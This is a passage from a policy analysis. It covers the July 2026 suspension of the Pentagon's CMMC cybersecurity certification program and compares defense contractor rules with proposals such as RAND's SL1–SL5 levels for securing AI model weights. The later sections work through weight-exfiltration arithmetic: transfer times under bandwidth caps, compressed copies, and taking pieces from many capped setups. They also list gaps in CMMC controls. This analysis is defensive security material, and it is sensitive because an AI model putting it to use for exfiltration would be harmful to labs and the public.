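The supply of assessors was growing too, from 92 C3PAOs and 633 certified assessors in December 2025 to more than 110 C3PAOs and 1,100 assessors by August 2026. But only 290 of the assessors in December were qualified to lead a team. To complete the nearly 27,000 audits needed each year, each would have had to lead an average of about 93, or nearly two a week.

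Critics sometimes overstated the assessor shortage by confusing firms with people. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, Host (2026) cited experts who wanted thousands of assessors instead of about 100. That is close to the number of assessment firms (C3PAOs), each of which can employ many assessors.

It is also unclear whether C3PAOs were already overloaded. In February 2026 they had 110 assessments in progress, or about one each, though that figure may leave out companies waiting to start. The number of certificates was close to or ahead of what the Pentagon's gradual plan projected, depending on when the first year began. The Cyber AB expected to have enough assessors by the end of 2028. The danger was that far more companies would seek audits at once when Phase 2 began.

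GAO warned in March 2026 that the Pentagon had no documented plan for what to do if there were too few assessors. Officials replied that they could waive the requirement for some contracts. GAO objected that waivers would not fix the shortage and that using them often could defeat the program's purpose. The Pentagon agreed to study the problem, but suspended Phase 2 four months later.

Hiring assessors quickly could also have made the audits less reliable. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) reviewed 11 C3PAOs and found that the Cyber AB had authorized four of them without verifying that their quality control leads were certified. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (2026), a survey-based study of assessors, describes anecdotal reports that assessors often decide for themselves how much evidence to sample. If so, two C3PAOs could examine the same network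 and reach different results.

By July 2025, companies had passed 269 of 277 completed assessments, or 97 percent. The high rate could reflect lenient assessors or well-prepared companies, and the first volunteers were probably better prepared than most.

### The suspension of July 13, 2026

The Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, announced the suspension on July 13 and issued two memoranda. In the first, Chief Information Officer Kirsten Davies suspended Phase 2 and all later milestones and created a task force to review the program. In the second, Under Secretary Michael Duffey, who oversees acquisition, told contracting officers how to carry out the suspension.

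Contracting officers could no longer require a C3PAO certificate or a Level 3 assessment. They had to remove these requirements from open invitations to bid as soon as possible, and from existing contracts before the next extension or at the next administrative change. In *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues (2026) advised clients of the law firm Holland & Knight that companies remained bound by the terms they had signed until those contracts were changed.

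Fuentes and colleagues also wrote that the Pentagon could still demand a C3PAO assessment at its discretion, but the Pentagon states on its CMMC page that the program "may only require self-assessments at two levels." Troutman Pepper Locke's *Years in the Making, Suspended in a Day* (2026) reads the memoranda the same way.

During the suspension, contractors still had to meet the 110 requirements, report incidents under DFARS 7012, post their scores and affirm their compliance every year. The Pentagon also ruled out waivers during the review, so a company could not use the suspension to avoid a self-assessment.

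The Pentagon gave several reasons for suspending CMMC. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) reports that Davies wrote that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry rapidly. The announcement cited high costs, a shortage of assessors and complicated regulatory timelines. It also said CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defense work, but gave no figure for how many had left.

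Some audits continued. The Cyber AB called the suspension "another momentary pause" and told companies they could still get certified voluntarily. Large contractors could also keep requirements they had set for their own reasons, and Elbit Systems of America told suppliers to check with their buyer before canceling an assessment. Private customers may therefore preserve some of the outside audits that the Pentagon no longer requires.

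### Two estimates of the cost

The main argument for the suspension was the cost to small businesses. The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that a small company that needs an outside audit could face total costs of up to about $593,800. The Pentagon's estimates, which cover three years, are much lower.

| Estimate for a small company | Pentagon | SBA |
|---|---|---|
| With an outside audit | $104,670 | About $593,800 |
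| With a self-assessment | $37,196 | About $388,600 |
| Difference | $67,474 | About $205,200 |
| Includes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements | No | Yes |

CSIS attributes most of the gap to differences in what the agencies counted. The SBA's total can include new computers, software licenses, monitoring and security staff, which the Pentagon left out.

That may not be the whole explanation. Fuentes and colleagues put the first-year cost of meeting the requirements at $148,200 for a small business. Adding the Pentagon's estimate for the audit gives about $253,000, less than half of the SBA's figure. Several years of running costs might account for the rest, but the SBA does not explain its calculation in the news release. The SBA also says that costs "can reach" its figure, so it may describe an expensive case rather than a typical one.

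By the SBA's figures, the suspension saves companies little because the 110 requirements remain in force. A company that assesses itself would still spend about $388,600, roughly two-thirds of the larger sum. It would save at most about $205,200 by the SBA's estimate, or $67,474 by the Pentagon's.

The SBA warned that more than 120,000 small businesses would have had to comply through a system with only about 100 approved assessors. The warning overstates how many businesses would likely have been waiting for an audit, because the total appears to include companies that could have assessed themselves.

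Small companies do have a problem with the timing of these costs. A company seeking its first defense contract may have to pay for new systems and an audit before it earns anything from the Pentagon, while a company that already holds contracts can spread the cost across them. During the rulemaking, companies asked the Pentagon to state that it would reimburse the cost of later assessments, but it declined. Companies bidding on fixed-price contracts have to guess the cost and include it in their bids.

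The federal government offers companies some free help. GAO reported that 21,535 companies were participating in Project Spectrum, a Pentagon program that offers cybersecurity training and advice. About 1,600 used the National Security Agency's services, which include threat warnings and checks for network weaknesses. These services can help a company meet some requirements, but they do not cover the cost of its equipment or audit.

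### The review

The task force had 60 days to review the program. It included leaders from the Pentagon's acquisition, intelligence and information offices, the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site. Davies declined to name them.

The Pentagon also asked industry seven questions, listed by the SBA Office of Advocacy, including which requirements reduced risk most, which cost the most for the least benefit, and whether companies used self-assessments to improve their security or only to comply. It told companies it would use the answers to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens", so it had already decided to reduce those burdens before it received the answers.

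More than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, arrived by the August 14 deadline. More than 3,000 people attended meetings around the country. Davies said in September that over half of the respondents supported the suspension and some reform (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*).

That majority is weak evidence of what the whole industry wants. Companies chose whether to respond, and those with complaints had more reason to. Some responses also came from associations that represent many firms, so the number of responses doesn't show how many companies held each view. A company could also support a pause without opposing outside audits, since it might want cheaper ones.

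The complaints about CUI are more informative because groups with different interests agreed on them. The SBA Office of Advocacy called uncertainty about CUI the "most frequently cited concern" of small businesses. Contractors' associations, including the Professional Services Council, also complained about unclear or inconsistent marking. Davies's office acknowledged in a LinkedIn post that the Pentagon's inconsistent marking had caused "operational friction."

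Marking too much information as CUI raises costs because more suppliers may have to comply. If a Navy office marks a whole set of drawings as CUI when only two are sensitive, every supplier that receives any of them may need to meet the 110 requirements. Respondents asked the Pentagon to mark only the sensitive parts of each document and publish standard guidance on common types of data. This would lower costs without weakening protection for sensitive information.

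EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, asked instead for more flexible requirements and better access to the Pentagon's compliance experts, according to *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026).

### The dispute over outside audits

Davies argued that CMMC measures security at a single moment, while threats keep changing. "Compliance doesn't equal security," she said. A company might pass an audit in March and connect an unprotected server to its network in April. She also wanted more attention to the machines that run factories. CMMC mainly protects data, but an attacker can delay a missile by shutting down a production line without stealing any data.

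This is a good criticism of relying on audits alone, but it also applies to Level 2 self-assessments, which are just as infrequent. The suspension therefore removed the outside assessor but kept the infrequent checks.

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a group of government contractors, also favored the suspension, arguing that the shortage of C3PAOs was driving up the price of certification. SBA Administrator Kelly Loeffler defended the decision despite the growing cyber risks from AI, saying it balanced security against the need to strengthen military supply chains during the Iran war (Washington Examiner, *Kelly Loeffler defends defense contractor cyber deregulation amid AI risks*, 2026).

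On the other side, former Pentagon chief information officer Katie Arrington argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong time to loosen the standard. The Cyber AB argued that private auditors were the only option left, because self-assessment had already failed and the Pentagon could not build a large enough inspection force of its own.

The Cyber AB would lose much of its purpose without outside audits, so its view is not neutral. But the inspector general's audits of contractors between 2018 and 2023 support its claim about self-assessment. The Cyber AB also said its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice audit and government assessment that followed, because technical staff had to report problems that their managers might see as the staff's own failures. Staff at many companies probably face the same temptation to underreport problems.

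Its claim that small businesses can afford the program is weaker. About 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses, and they had to pass an assessment against the same 110 requirements. But these firms specialize in cybersecurity, while a machine shop with 20 employees may have nobody who knows how to set up encrypted storage or review network logs.

Companies that had already paid for certification also complained, because they lost some of the advantage they had expected over competitors that had waited. By the Pentagon's estimates, 2,000 certified companies would spend a little over $200 million on assessments over three years. The Cyber AB asked the Pentagon to keep existing certificates valid under any new system, and warned that C3PAOs would struggle to survive another long delay.

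Companies that paid for certification may still benefit from it. A certificate can help a company defend itself if someone accuses it of misreporting its security. Fuentes and colleagues also cite industry reports that assessors have found export control violations that companies did not know about.

The Pentagon cannot ignore small suppliers, because they can hold valuable information too. In August 2026, IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for the Patriot and THAAD missile defense systems, disclosed that an attacker had broken into an employee's email account. The attacker could have reached engineering documents, though the company had found no evidence of theft. The incident does not show that an audit would have prevented the break-in.

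Although the two sides disagree about the suspension, the Cyber AB also wants continuous monitoring, tests in which people try to break in, and more attention to factory equipment. A certified company that makes a significant change to its network currently needs another full assessment, which may discourage it from improving its security. The Cyber AB proposed that assessors check only what changed. It also suggested cutting the minimum number of assessors per audit from three to two, and replacing the government's background investigation of assessors, which takes several months, with a commercial one.

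These changes would make audits cheaper and more useful. The evidence supports trying them before abandoning outside audits, because self-assessment has a poor record. Still, 2,000 certificates show only that companies can pass an audit. To find out whether audits reduce theft, the Pentagon would need to compare breaches at certified companies with those at similar companies that assessed themselves.

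### Next steps after the review

The task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (October 27, 2026).

The Pentagon suspended Phase 2 with memoranda, but replacing it may take much longer. Some reforms, such as partial assessments after a network changes, would require the Pentagon to amend the program rule. The original rule took effect almost a year after the Pentagon published the draft.

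Congress has considered helping companies pay for assessments. A Senate defense bill would create grants of up to $100,000 for small businesses and new contractors that need a Level 2 assessment. Its total budget of $50 million would cover only 500 companies at the maximum amount. The bill stalled in July after a procedural vote failed, 50 to 46. The House passed its own defense bill that month, with only a request for a Pentagon briefing on how CMMC affects small businesses instead of grants. CSIS suggested ten-year loans as another option and pointed to existing state grants in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon.

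In June 2026, the government revised its proposal to extend CUI protections to nearly all federal contractors. The new draft would require Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 and rely on companies' own attestations, with no outside audits. The government planned to finish the rule by the end of 2026. A company might then have to follow Revision 2 in its work for the Navy and Revision 3 in its work for NASA.

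## Proposals to secure AI labs to defense standards, 2023 to 2025

While the Pentagon was revising CMMC, AI labs began to write security rules for themselves. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published a draft that December, both promising stronger safeguards as models became more capable. Such policies often named the attackers a model should withstand but did not list the measures that would stop them, so outsiders could not easily judge the promises. RAND tried to fill this gap with *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 after an interim version in 2023.

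### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's report introduced the scale from SL1 to SL5. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. They listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribing an employee or breaking in with weapons. The experts then rated how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker.

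Each security level is the protection a lab needs against one class of attacker. Defenses against an attack method start at the lowest level whose attackers could use that method. For example, eight of the 38 methods were probably feasible only for states, so defenses against them start at SL4. RAND describes the resources in the table as rough thresholds on a continuous scale.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Their resources | Typical measures |
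|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited skills, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stored only on servers; security tests by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and disloyal employees | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; an insider threat program |
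| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | The top states can run more than 100 such operations a year | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight storage; no personal devices nearby |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network for the weights; supervision of everyone who enters |

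Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The higher levels also require more independent layers of defense in case some fail, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

RAND built parts of the defense rules into the scale. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171 or an equivalent, and eventually CMMC Level 3. SL5 includes protection equivalent to what the government requires for Top Secret compartmented information. RAND therefore placed even the Pentagon's strictest rules for unclassified data at a level meant to stop criminals and insiders, below the levels meant to stop a state.

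In 2024 RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach SL5. It believed that existing products and standard practices could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and labs would probably need help from national security agencies.

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation. Some also wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, while others considered such a limit unnecessary or impractical. The evidence is therefore weakest for SL4 and SL5, the levels that matter most for preventing theft by states.

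### How others have used the scale

RAND wrote that its lists of measures were neither a complete standard nor a compliance program, but others soon used its security levels as targets. Google DeepMind planned to apply SL2 to models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, criticized this choice in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), pointing out that SL2 would not protect a model from organized criminals or insiders. He also found that OpenAI had committed to no specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

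This criticism was possible because DeepMind had named a level on the scale that others could look up. But labs still assess for themselves whether they have reached a level, as defense contractors did under DFARS 7012.

Mitch and colleagues compared the scale's 126 measures at SL2 through SL4 with five sets of security guidance, including NIST SP 800-53. They found no detailed standard for several important measures, such as monitoring how staff interact with the weights.

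Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later created a second scale for algorithmic insights. A lab that wants to protect its insights must first secure its weights to an appropriate level and then add further measures. The two levels can differ, so a lab that thinks spies are more interested in its weights could aim for SL4 for the weights and only the second level for its insights.

The scale has also guided engineering. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes an SL5 facility for running trained models, with devices that let data travel in only one direction. The design limits outside connections and keeps the software fixed, which a lab that updates its products often would find hard to accept. A draft standard from March 2026 also covers SL5.

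### Calls for clearances and secure facilities

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known call for military-style security in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that AI could do the work of AI researchers by about 2027 and that China would try to steal the technology. He considered protecting the labs' algorithmic secrets the most urgent task, because a leak within a year or two of the essay could give away the advances behind later, more powerful models.

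Aschenbrenner wanted data centers with no outside network connection and physical security like that of a military base. Researchers would have security clearances, be monitored constantly, and work in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a space built to keep out eavesdroppers. He argued that private companies could not achieve this alone and expected the government to become closely involved in the most advanced AI projects. His case depends heavily on his forecast of rapid progress, because slower progress would give labs more time to add security gradually.

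Nevo proposed a national program in 2025 that would make SL5 possible within two or three years. The White House would coordinate it across the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments. The main proposals were:

- Software: agencies would give labs better methods for auditing the code they depend on, and develop tools to replace insecure parts.
- Hardware: agencies would share technology that makes chips harder to tamper with, and map where AI components come from.
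- People: the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and DCSA would develop screening for staff with access to sensitive systems.
- Buildings: the government would test small, secure data centers before building full-scale ones.
- Operations: the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems every three months, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion and deception.

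Nevo described the goal as "optionality." The government would develop the tools now, and labs or agencies would use them if a model became important enough. He argued that this would not in itself slow AI development. That is reasonable for research and small pilots, which would be useful even if the government never went further, but less convincing for the full-scale data centers, which the government would own and would cost tens of billions of dollars. After spending that much, officials would be under pressure to make labs use the data centers.

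Critics worried that labs would lose staff. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, predicted that top engineers would join a startup if they had to live in rural North Dakota. Nevo replied that SL5 would apply the strictest rules only to small groups and would not put a whole company in a SCIF, because most lab work does not require reading the full weights directly.

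Nevo's reply is good for model weights but weaker for the algorithmic secrets that worried Aschenbrenner most, because researchers use these secrets in their daily conversations and code. A government program would therefore have to decide whether it was protecting weights or secrets before anyone could estimate how many researchers it would drive away.

Even an SL5 building would not fully protect a model that the public can use. Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no way to put an AI system online and be sure that nobody could extract its weights or other sensitive information. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model using queries that any ordinary customer could send.

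### RAND's comparison of security regimes

These proposals described how labs could protect themselves but gave less attention to how the government could make them do it. Mitch and colleagues addressed that question for RAND in 2025. They compared the NISP and DFARS 7012 with security rules for nuclear plants, chemical plants, the power grid, health records, payment cards and cloud services. They count seven regimes but list eight. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025.

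They concluded that a regime needs four elements:

- Leadership and capacity: the overseer needs legal authority, expertise and enough staff. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and breaches rose.
- Security requirements: firms need to know what they must achieve. The NISP dictates detailed procedures, while the chemical rules set 18 goals and let each plant decide how to meet them. Detailed rules are easier to enforce but can encourage box-ticking. Broad goals suit more kinds of firms, but inspectors then have to judge each firm's plan.
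- Verification: someone independent has to check. Health regulators relied on self-assessments at first and found widespread violations when they began auditing, much as the Pentagon did under DFARS 7012.
- Enforcement: the overseer needs penalties, such as fines, the loss of a license or contract, or public exposure. Most overseers use them sparingly and first give firms time to fix problems.

Mitch and colleagues also recommend matching requirements to each firm's risk and resources, and consulting the firms that have to follow them.

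The nuclear and chemical rules make companies guard against disasters that would mostly harm other people, while the NISP and DFARS 7012 protect government information in private hands. Mitch and colleagues used the nuclear and chemical rules as the analogy for a law against the theft of dangerous models, and the defense rules as the analogy for a program to secure AI that the government itself uses. Their analysis therefore suggests that contractor rules are a better model for protecting government work than for keeping all frontier models away from foreign states.

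### Three possible regimes and self-regulation

The strictest regime that Mitch and colleagues outlined would require a new law. An institute in the Commerce Department would set security standards for AI developers, with tougher requirements for models that took more computation to train. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to defend against attacks by states, undergo government break-in tests and report serious incidents within 72 hours, the same deadline as in DFARS 7012. Fines for the worst violations could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, perhaps up to 2 percent of a company's annual revenue. The institute could also stop a lab from training or releasing a model.

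Another regime would use federal purchasing by extending FedRAMP, the government's program for approving cloud services, to AI developers whose models federal agencies use. Outside assessors would test each lab. The required security level would depend on the data: up to SL3 for personnel records, SL4 for law enforcement data and SL5 for Secret or Top Secret information. RAND had concluded a year earlier that SL5 was not yet possible, so agencies would have had to accept a lower level or do without frontier models for classified work.

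The industry could also run its own certification through a consortium. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept outside audits and the consortium's decisions. A public register would list the certified models, and the consortium could suspend a lab that failed to fix its problems.

Under self-regulation, labs would choose their own security measures and the government would offer help. Federal agencies could write technical standards, share intelligence about foreign hackers and test labs' defenses. Government testers can imitate a patient attacker better than most private firms. CISA's team once spent eight months attacking a federal agency's network, while commercial tests usually last two or three months. But the government cut that team's staff in early 2025, and labs may not want officials inside their networks.

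The government could also help labs vet employees. It could give clearances to researchers whose work is important to the country even if their employer has no federal contract, though only citizens would qualify. Alternatively, it could check people for ties to foreign intelligence services and let the lab decide what to do with the results. These checks could cover foreign researchers but would require new legal authority.

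Mitch and colleagues rated the four approaches:

| Approach | Security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards required by law | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low in their summary, moderate in their detailed comparison |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

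These ratings are judgments about hypothetical programs. The researchers spoke with relatively few current lab employees, and some federal experts were reluctant to give interviews during the change of administration. Public data on breaches and other outcomes was also too limited to show which existing regimes produce the best security.

The "high" rating for a law depends on Congress and the regulator doing their jobs well, which the study's own cases give reason to doubt. Congress let the legal authority for the chemical rules expire in 2023, so CISA can no longer enforce them. An earlier audit found that the government had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade, a delay that would make an AI rule nearly useless.

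### The weakness of a purchasing rule

The government could introduce a purchasing rule faster than a law by using its existing authority over contracts, and more labs might accept the rule as federal demand for AI grows. Nevo cites a rise of almost 1,200 percent in the value of federal AI contracts in the year to August 2023, to as much as $4.6 billion.

A purchasing rule can protect government information without covering every company, because a machine shop that decides the NISP is too expensive never receives the classified drawings. But an AI lab that refuses federal contracts still has its model weights, and a foreign state could steal them. A purchasing rule therefore can't protect frontier AI unless nearly every leading lab wants to sell to the government.

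Security rules can also cover only part of a lab. Mitch and colleagues note that federal agencies could already use OpenAI and Anthropic models through approved cloud services, but that the developers did not have to apply all the same controls to the systems where they built the models. The government could write a contract that covered those systems too, but this might drive away labs that earn most of their income from other customers.

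### Do labs need government rules?

Opponents of government rules argue that labs already have good reasons to protect their property, since a stolen model could help a competitor and damage the lab's reputation. The leading labs also have money and skilled engineers, and may understand their own systems better than a regulator would. Several have published security policies without being legally required to.

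The main reply is that a lab would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign intelligence service used a stolen model to attack a power company, the lab might not lose any customers. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a weakness in an AI system to exploit in a war. The lab's profits would not suffer in peacetime, so it would have little commercial reason to spend heavily on finding the weakness.

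Competition may make this worse, because a lab that accepts slower research for better security could fall behind one that does not. Mitch and colleagues cite former lab employees who described a lax approach to safety and security. Those accounts suggest that a lab's interest in protecting its secrets is not always enough to make it secure, though they do not show how secure the labs are today.

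Strong incentives to keep a secret can also fail to protect it from a state. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, many of whose plans China stole although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone. The theft is poor evidence for copying the defense rules, because companies with facility clearances built the F-35.

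Opponents also warn that strict rules would favor large companies, which can spread the cost of guards, auditors and lawyers over more revenue. This has happened to some extent in defense, where small firms report that the NISP and cybersecurity rules keep them out. The concern is weaker for frontier companies, which already spend enormous sums to train a model, than for smaller developers, if the rules cover them. The law that Mitch and colleagues outlined would require even developers in its lowest tier to register their models and certify that they met basic standards.

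The risk of slower research is a stronger objection. A common rule would keep American labs from gaining an advantage over each other by neglecting security, but it would not bind their Chinese competitors. If security measures delayed American models by several months, the United States could lose some of the lead it was trying to protect. It could also lose that lead at once through a theft. Neither side has measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a lab, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would hurt productivity.

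The choice therefore depends largely on how dangerous a stolen model would be. Mitch and colleagues think strict government rules may be justified if AI could cause a catastrophe, and that lighter approaches are more suitable if the risks are moderate. They acknowledge that poor security in AI has not yet caused a disaster comparable to those that shaped rules in other industries.

In early 2025, Anthropic asked the government for technical security standards, faster clearances for AI staff, and classified channels for sharing information about threats. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released that July, also favored cooperation over regulation. It proposed better intelligence about risks to AI and a new center where companies could share information about threats.

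## Would the CMMC controls stop theft of model weights?

A leading intelligence service could probably still steal model weights from a lab that met every CMMC requirement, though the theft would be much harder than at a lab with weak passwords and unpatched servers. According to NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2021), the 110 requirements at Level 2 "are not designed to address the APT", meaning advanced attackers such as state intelligence services.

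The 24 further requirements at Level 3, which come from that 2021 publication (SP 800-172), do address such attackers. But RAND expected less, and thought they would be useful against persistent attackers who do not work for a state.

### Comparing the two lists

The table compares CMMC with the measures a lab would need at SL3 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. "Covered" means that a CMMC requirement has the same purpose, even if RAND's version is stricter.

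| Measure | SL3 to SL5 | CMMC Levels 2 and 3 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Staff get only the access they need, and few can reach the weights | Staff get only the access they need | Covered |
| Logging | Nobody can edit the records of who used the weights | The company traces actions to users and protects its logs | Covered |
| Multifactor login | Hardware security keys | Any suitable second factor | Covered |
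| Data in storage and in transit | Encryption of the weights | Encryption in transit and protection in storage | Covered |
| Break-in tests | Continuous tests, some by an elite outside team | At least one test a year (Level 3) | Partly |
| Staff screening | Extensive screening every six months for people with access | Screening before access, and action if damaging information emerges (Level 3) | Partly |
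| Isolation | Separate machines for the weights (SL4), then a completely isolated network except for serving customers (SL5) | Physical or software isolation (Level 3) | Partly |
| Hardware supply chain | Audits of the code in all hardware (SL4) | Monitoring of supply chain risks and a plan for them (Level 3) | Partly |
| Insider collusion | Even two people together cannot enter the weight storage without further approval (SL4) | Division of duties, to stop one person acting alone | Missing |
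| Decoys | Fake copies of the weights that set off an alarm (SL3) | None | Missing |
| Limits on outbound data | Limits on some connections (SL3), then on all of them (SL4) | None | Missing |
| Confidential computing | Protection of the weights while chips are using them (SL4) | None | Missing |

The measures CMMC covers are valuable. RAND's experts disagreed about many things but overwhelmingly agreed that a lab needs sound basic security, partly because its other defenses depend on it.

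Where CMMC only partly covers a measure, a lab has a lot of freedom in how it complies. For example, Level 3 requires a lab to monitor supply chain risks, but the lab could do this by reviewing its suppliers without ever examining the software built into its chips. RAND's SL4 calls for an audit of that software. In 2024, RAND described network cards and GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, as a particularly large gap.

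CMMC does not cover the protection of model weights while they are in use. A lab can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model, and an intruder who controls the server could copy them then. With confidential computing, the chip decrypts the weights inside a sealed area, keeps the key there and releases only the model's answers. RAND's experts strongly favored this technique, although the versions available for GPUs in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks. By 2025 it was available in new GPUs, but nobody had used it at the scale of frontier training, according to Mitch and colleagues. Anthropic asked the government that year to develop technical standards for confidential computing.

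CMMC's gaps partly come from the standards behind it. NIST derived SP 800-172 from its larger catalog, SP 800-53. The measures for which Mitch and colleagues found no explicit standard, in that catalog or in other guidance, include:

- confidential computing and other new hardware protections
- detecting or altering answers that could help an attacker reconstruct the model
- high-quality decoys, and monitoring systems that most employees cannot see
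- regular attempts by the lab itself to smuggle its weights out
- vetting investors
- keeping four independent layers of defense

The Pentagon could not fill these gaps by choosing more controls from an existing list. Investor vetting is a partial exception, because the foreign ownership rules for cleared companies address similar issues.

NIST finalized a new version of SP 800-172 in May 2026. It has 80 new controls, and much of the new material concerns suppliers. But *Contractors Should Prepare as NIST Finalizes Enhanced Security Requirements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that CMMC Level 3 will keep using 24 controls from the 2021 version until the Pentagon changes its rules. Since July 2026, contracting officers have not been allowed to require Level 3.

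### How fast a model could leave

Limits on outbound data are probably the most useful of the missing controls, because weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored as two bytes, has weights that take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes). Over a connection of 1 gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte) per second, a thief could copy them in about 4.4 hours. If the lab's equipment let only 10 gigabytes leave each day, the same theft would take 200 days.

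The thief might take a compressed copy instead of a full one. RAND warns that models still perform decently when each parameter is reduced to four bits, which would shrink this model to 500 GB. The table shows how long stealing each copy would take under different limits, including RAND's examples for SL4 and SL5.

| Limit on outbound data | Full copy (2 TB) | Compressed copy (500 GB) |
|---|---|---|
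| None, on a 1-gigabit connection | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 GB a day | 200 days | 50 days |
| 50 GB a month (SL5) | 40 months | 10 months |
| 5 percent of the weights' size a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years |

For a model of this size, the SL5 limit allows more data out than the SL4 limit. But the SL5 limit applies to an isolated network, where several people must review and approve anything that leaves.

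A lab should also allow for better compression and for thieves who need only part of a model. RAND suggests assuming that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their actual size. On that assumption, a thief needs to copy only 200 GB, which would take 20 days under a cap of 10 GB a day.

No CMMC requirement sets such a cap. DoD's overview lists all 134 requirements at Levels 2 and 3, and none limits how much data can leave a network in a given time. The closest ones require a company to:

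- control the flow of CUI according to approved authorizations
- block network traffic unless the company has allowed it
- monitor outbound traffic for signs of attack
- use secure methods to transfer information between separate parts of its systems (Level 3)

A lab could meet the first two controls with a firewall that lets approved servers send data to approved destinations. If a thief took over an approved server and sent the weights to an approved destination, the firewall would not slow the transfer. The lab could add a cap on outbound data, but an assessor could not fail the lab for leaving one out.

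Monitoring might still catch the theft. A Level 3 company operates a security operations center around the clock, and someone there could notice the traffic and cut the connection. But the company's response team has up to 24 hours to deploy, and at 1 gigabit per second the thief would finish almost 20 hours before that deadline.

Some experts told RAND that caps were incredibly useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very disruptive. A rough calculation suggests why. If 100 million customers each receive 1,000 words a day, at six bytes a word, the lab sends out 600 GB of ordinary text daily, 60 times the 10 GB cap.

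RAND's approach allows a lab to keep copies of the weights in several protected setups, each with its own limit on how much data it can send out. If the limit were 5 percent of the weights' size a year, each setup could send out about 0.27 GB a day, and the lab would need roughly 2,200 setups to serve these customers. The setups would probably all run the same software, so a thief who found a flaw in it could take a different piece of the model from each one and have all 2 TB in a little over three days.

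A cap therefore works best with another SL4 measure, which is to fit every connection with simple hardware that can only pass requests to the model and return its answers. The thief would then have to disguise the weights as answers, and the lab could look for that.

### Why a small enclave does not suit model weights

A machine shop can confine the strict requirements to an enclave of one server and a few workstations, a method that NIST also described in a September 2025 draft. A lab needs its weights in many more places. RAND lists five settings where labs must protect them: training, research on trained models, the lab's internal use, the public service, and customers' own premises. In all of them, chips must hold the weights in memory to run the model. If each chip has 100 GB of memory, one copy of the 2 TB model needs at least 20 chips, and a service that runs 1,000 copies needs 20,000.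 An enclave around those chips would contain most of the lab's business and would have to answer a constant stream of requests from the public.

A very large enclave is still possible. At SL4, the boundary can surround a whole data center and leave the lab's own offices outside. The lab cannot do much about the number of chips inside, but it can reduce the number of people and connections that reach them. For SL3, RAND suggests these limits:

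- 100 people who can run their own code on the weights, with a cap on what comes out
- 50 people who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network
- 20 people who can copy them

Everyone else would use interfaces that return results but never the weights. These interfaces need careful design, because even if a function returned only one parameter per call, a thief could call it a trillion times. Much existing research software, including popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally, would also fail RAND's test because it gives users full access to the weights. The lab would have to rebuild these tools or restrict them to an isolated room.

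The rules for labs that rent computers also fall short of SL4. Under DFARS 7012, contractors can use cloud providers that meet the equivalent of the government's Moderate baseline, while SL4 requires controls equivalent to its High baseline and a separate room for the lab's hardware. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet SL4, although a more specialized service might.

Partial protection is risky because every copy of the weights is equally useful to a thief, including any copy outside the certified enclave.

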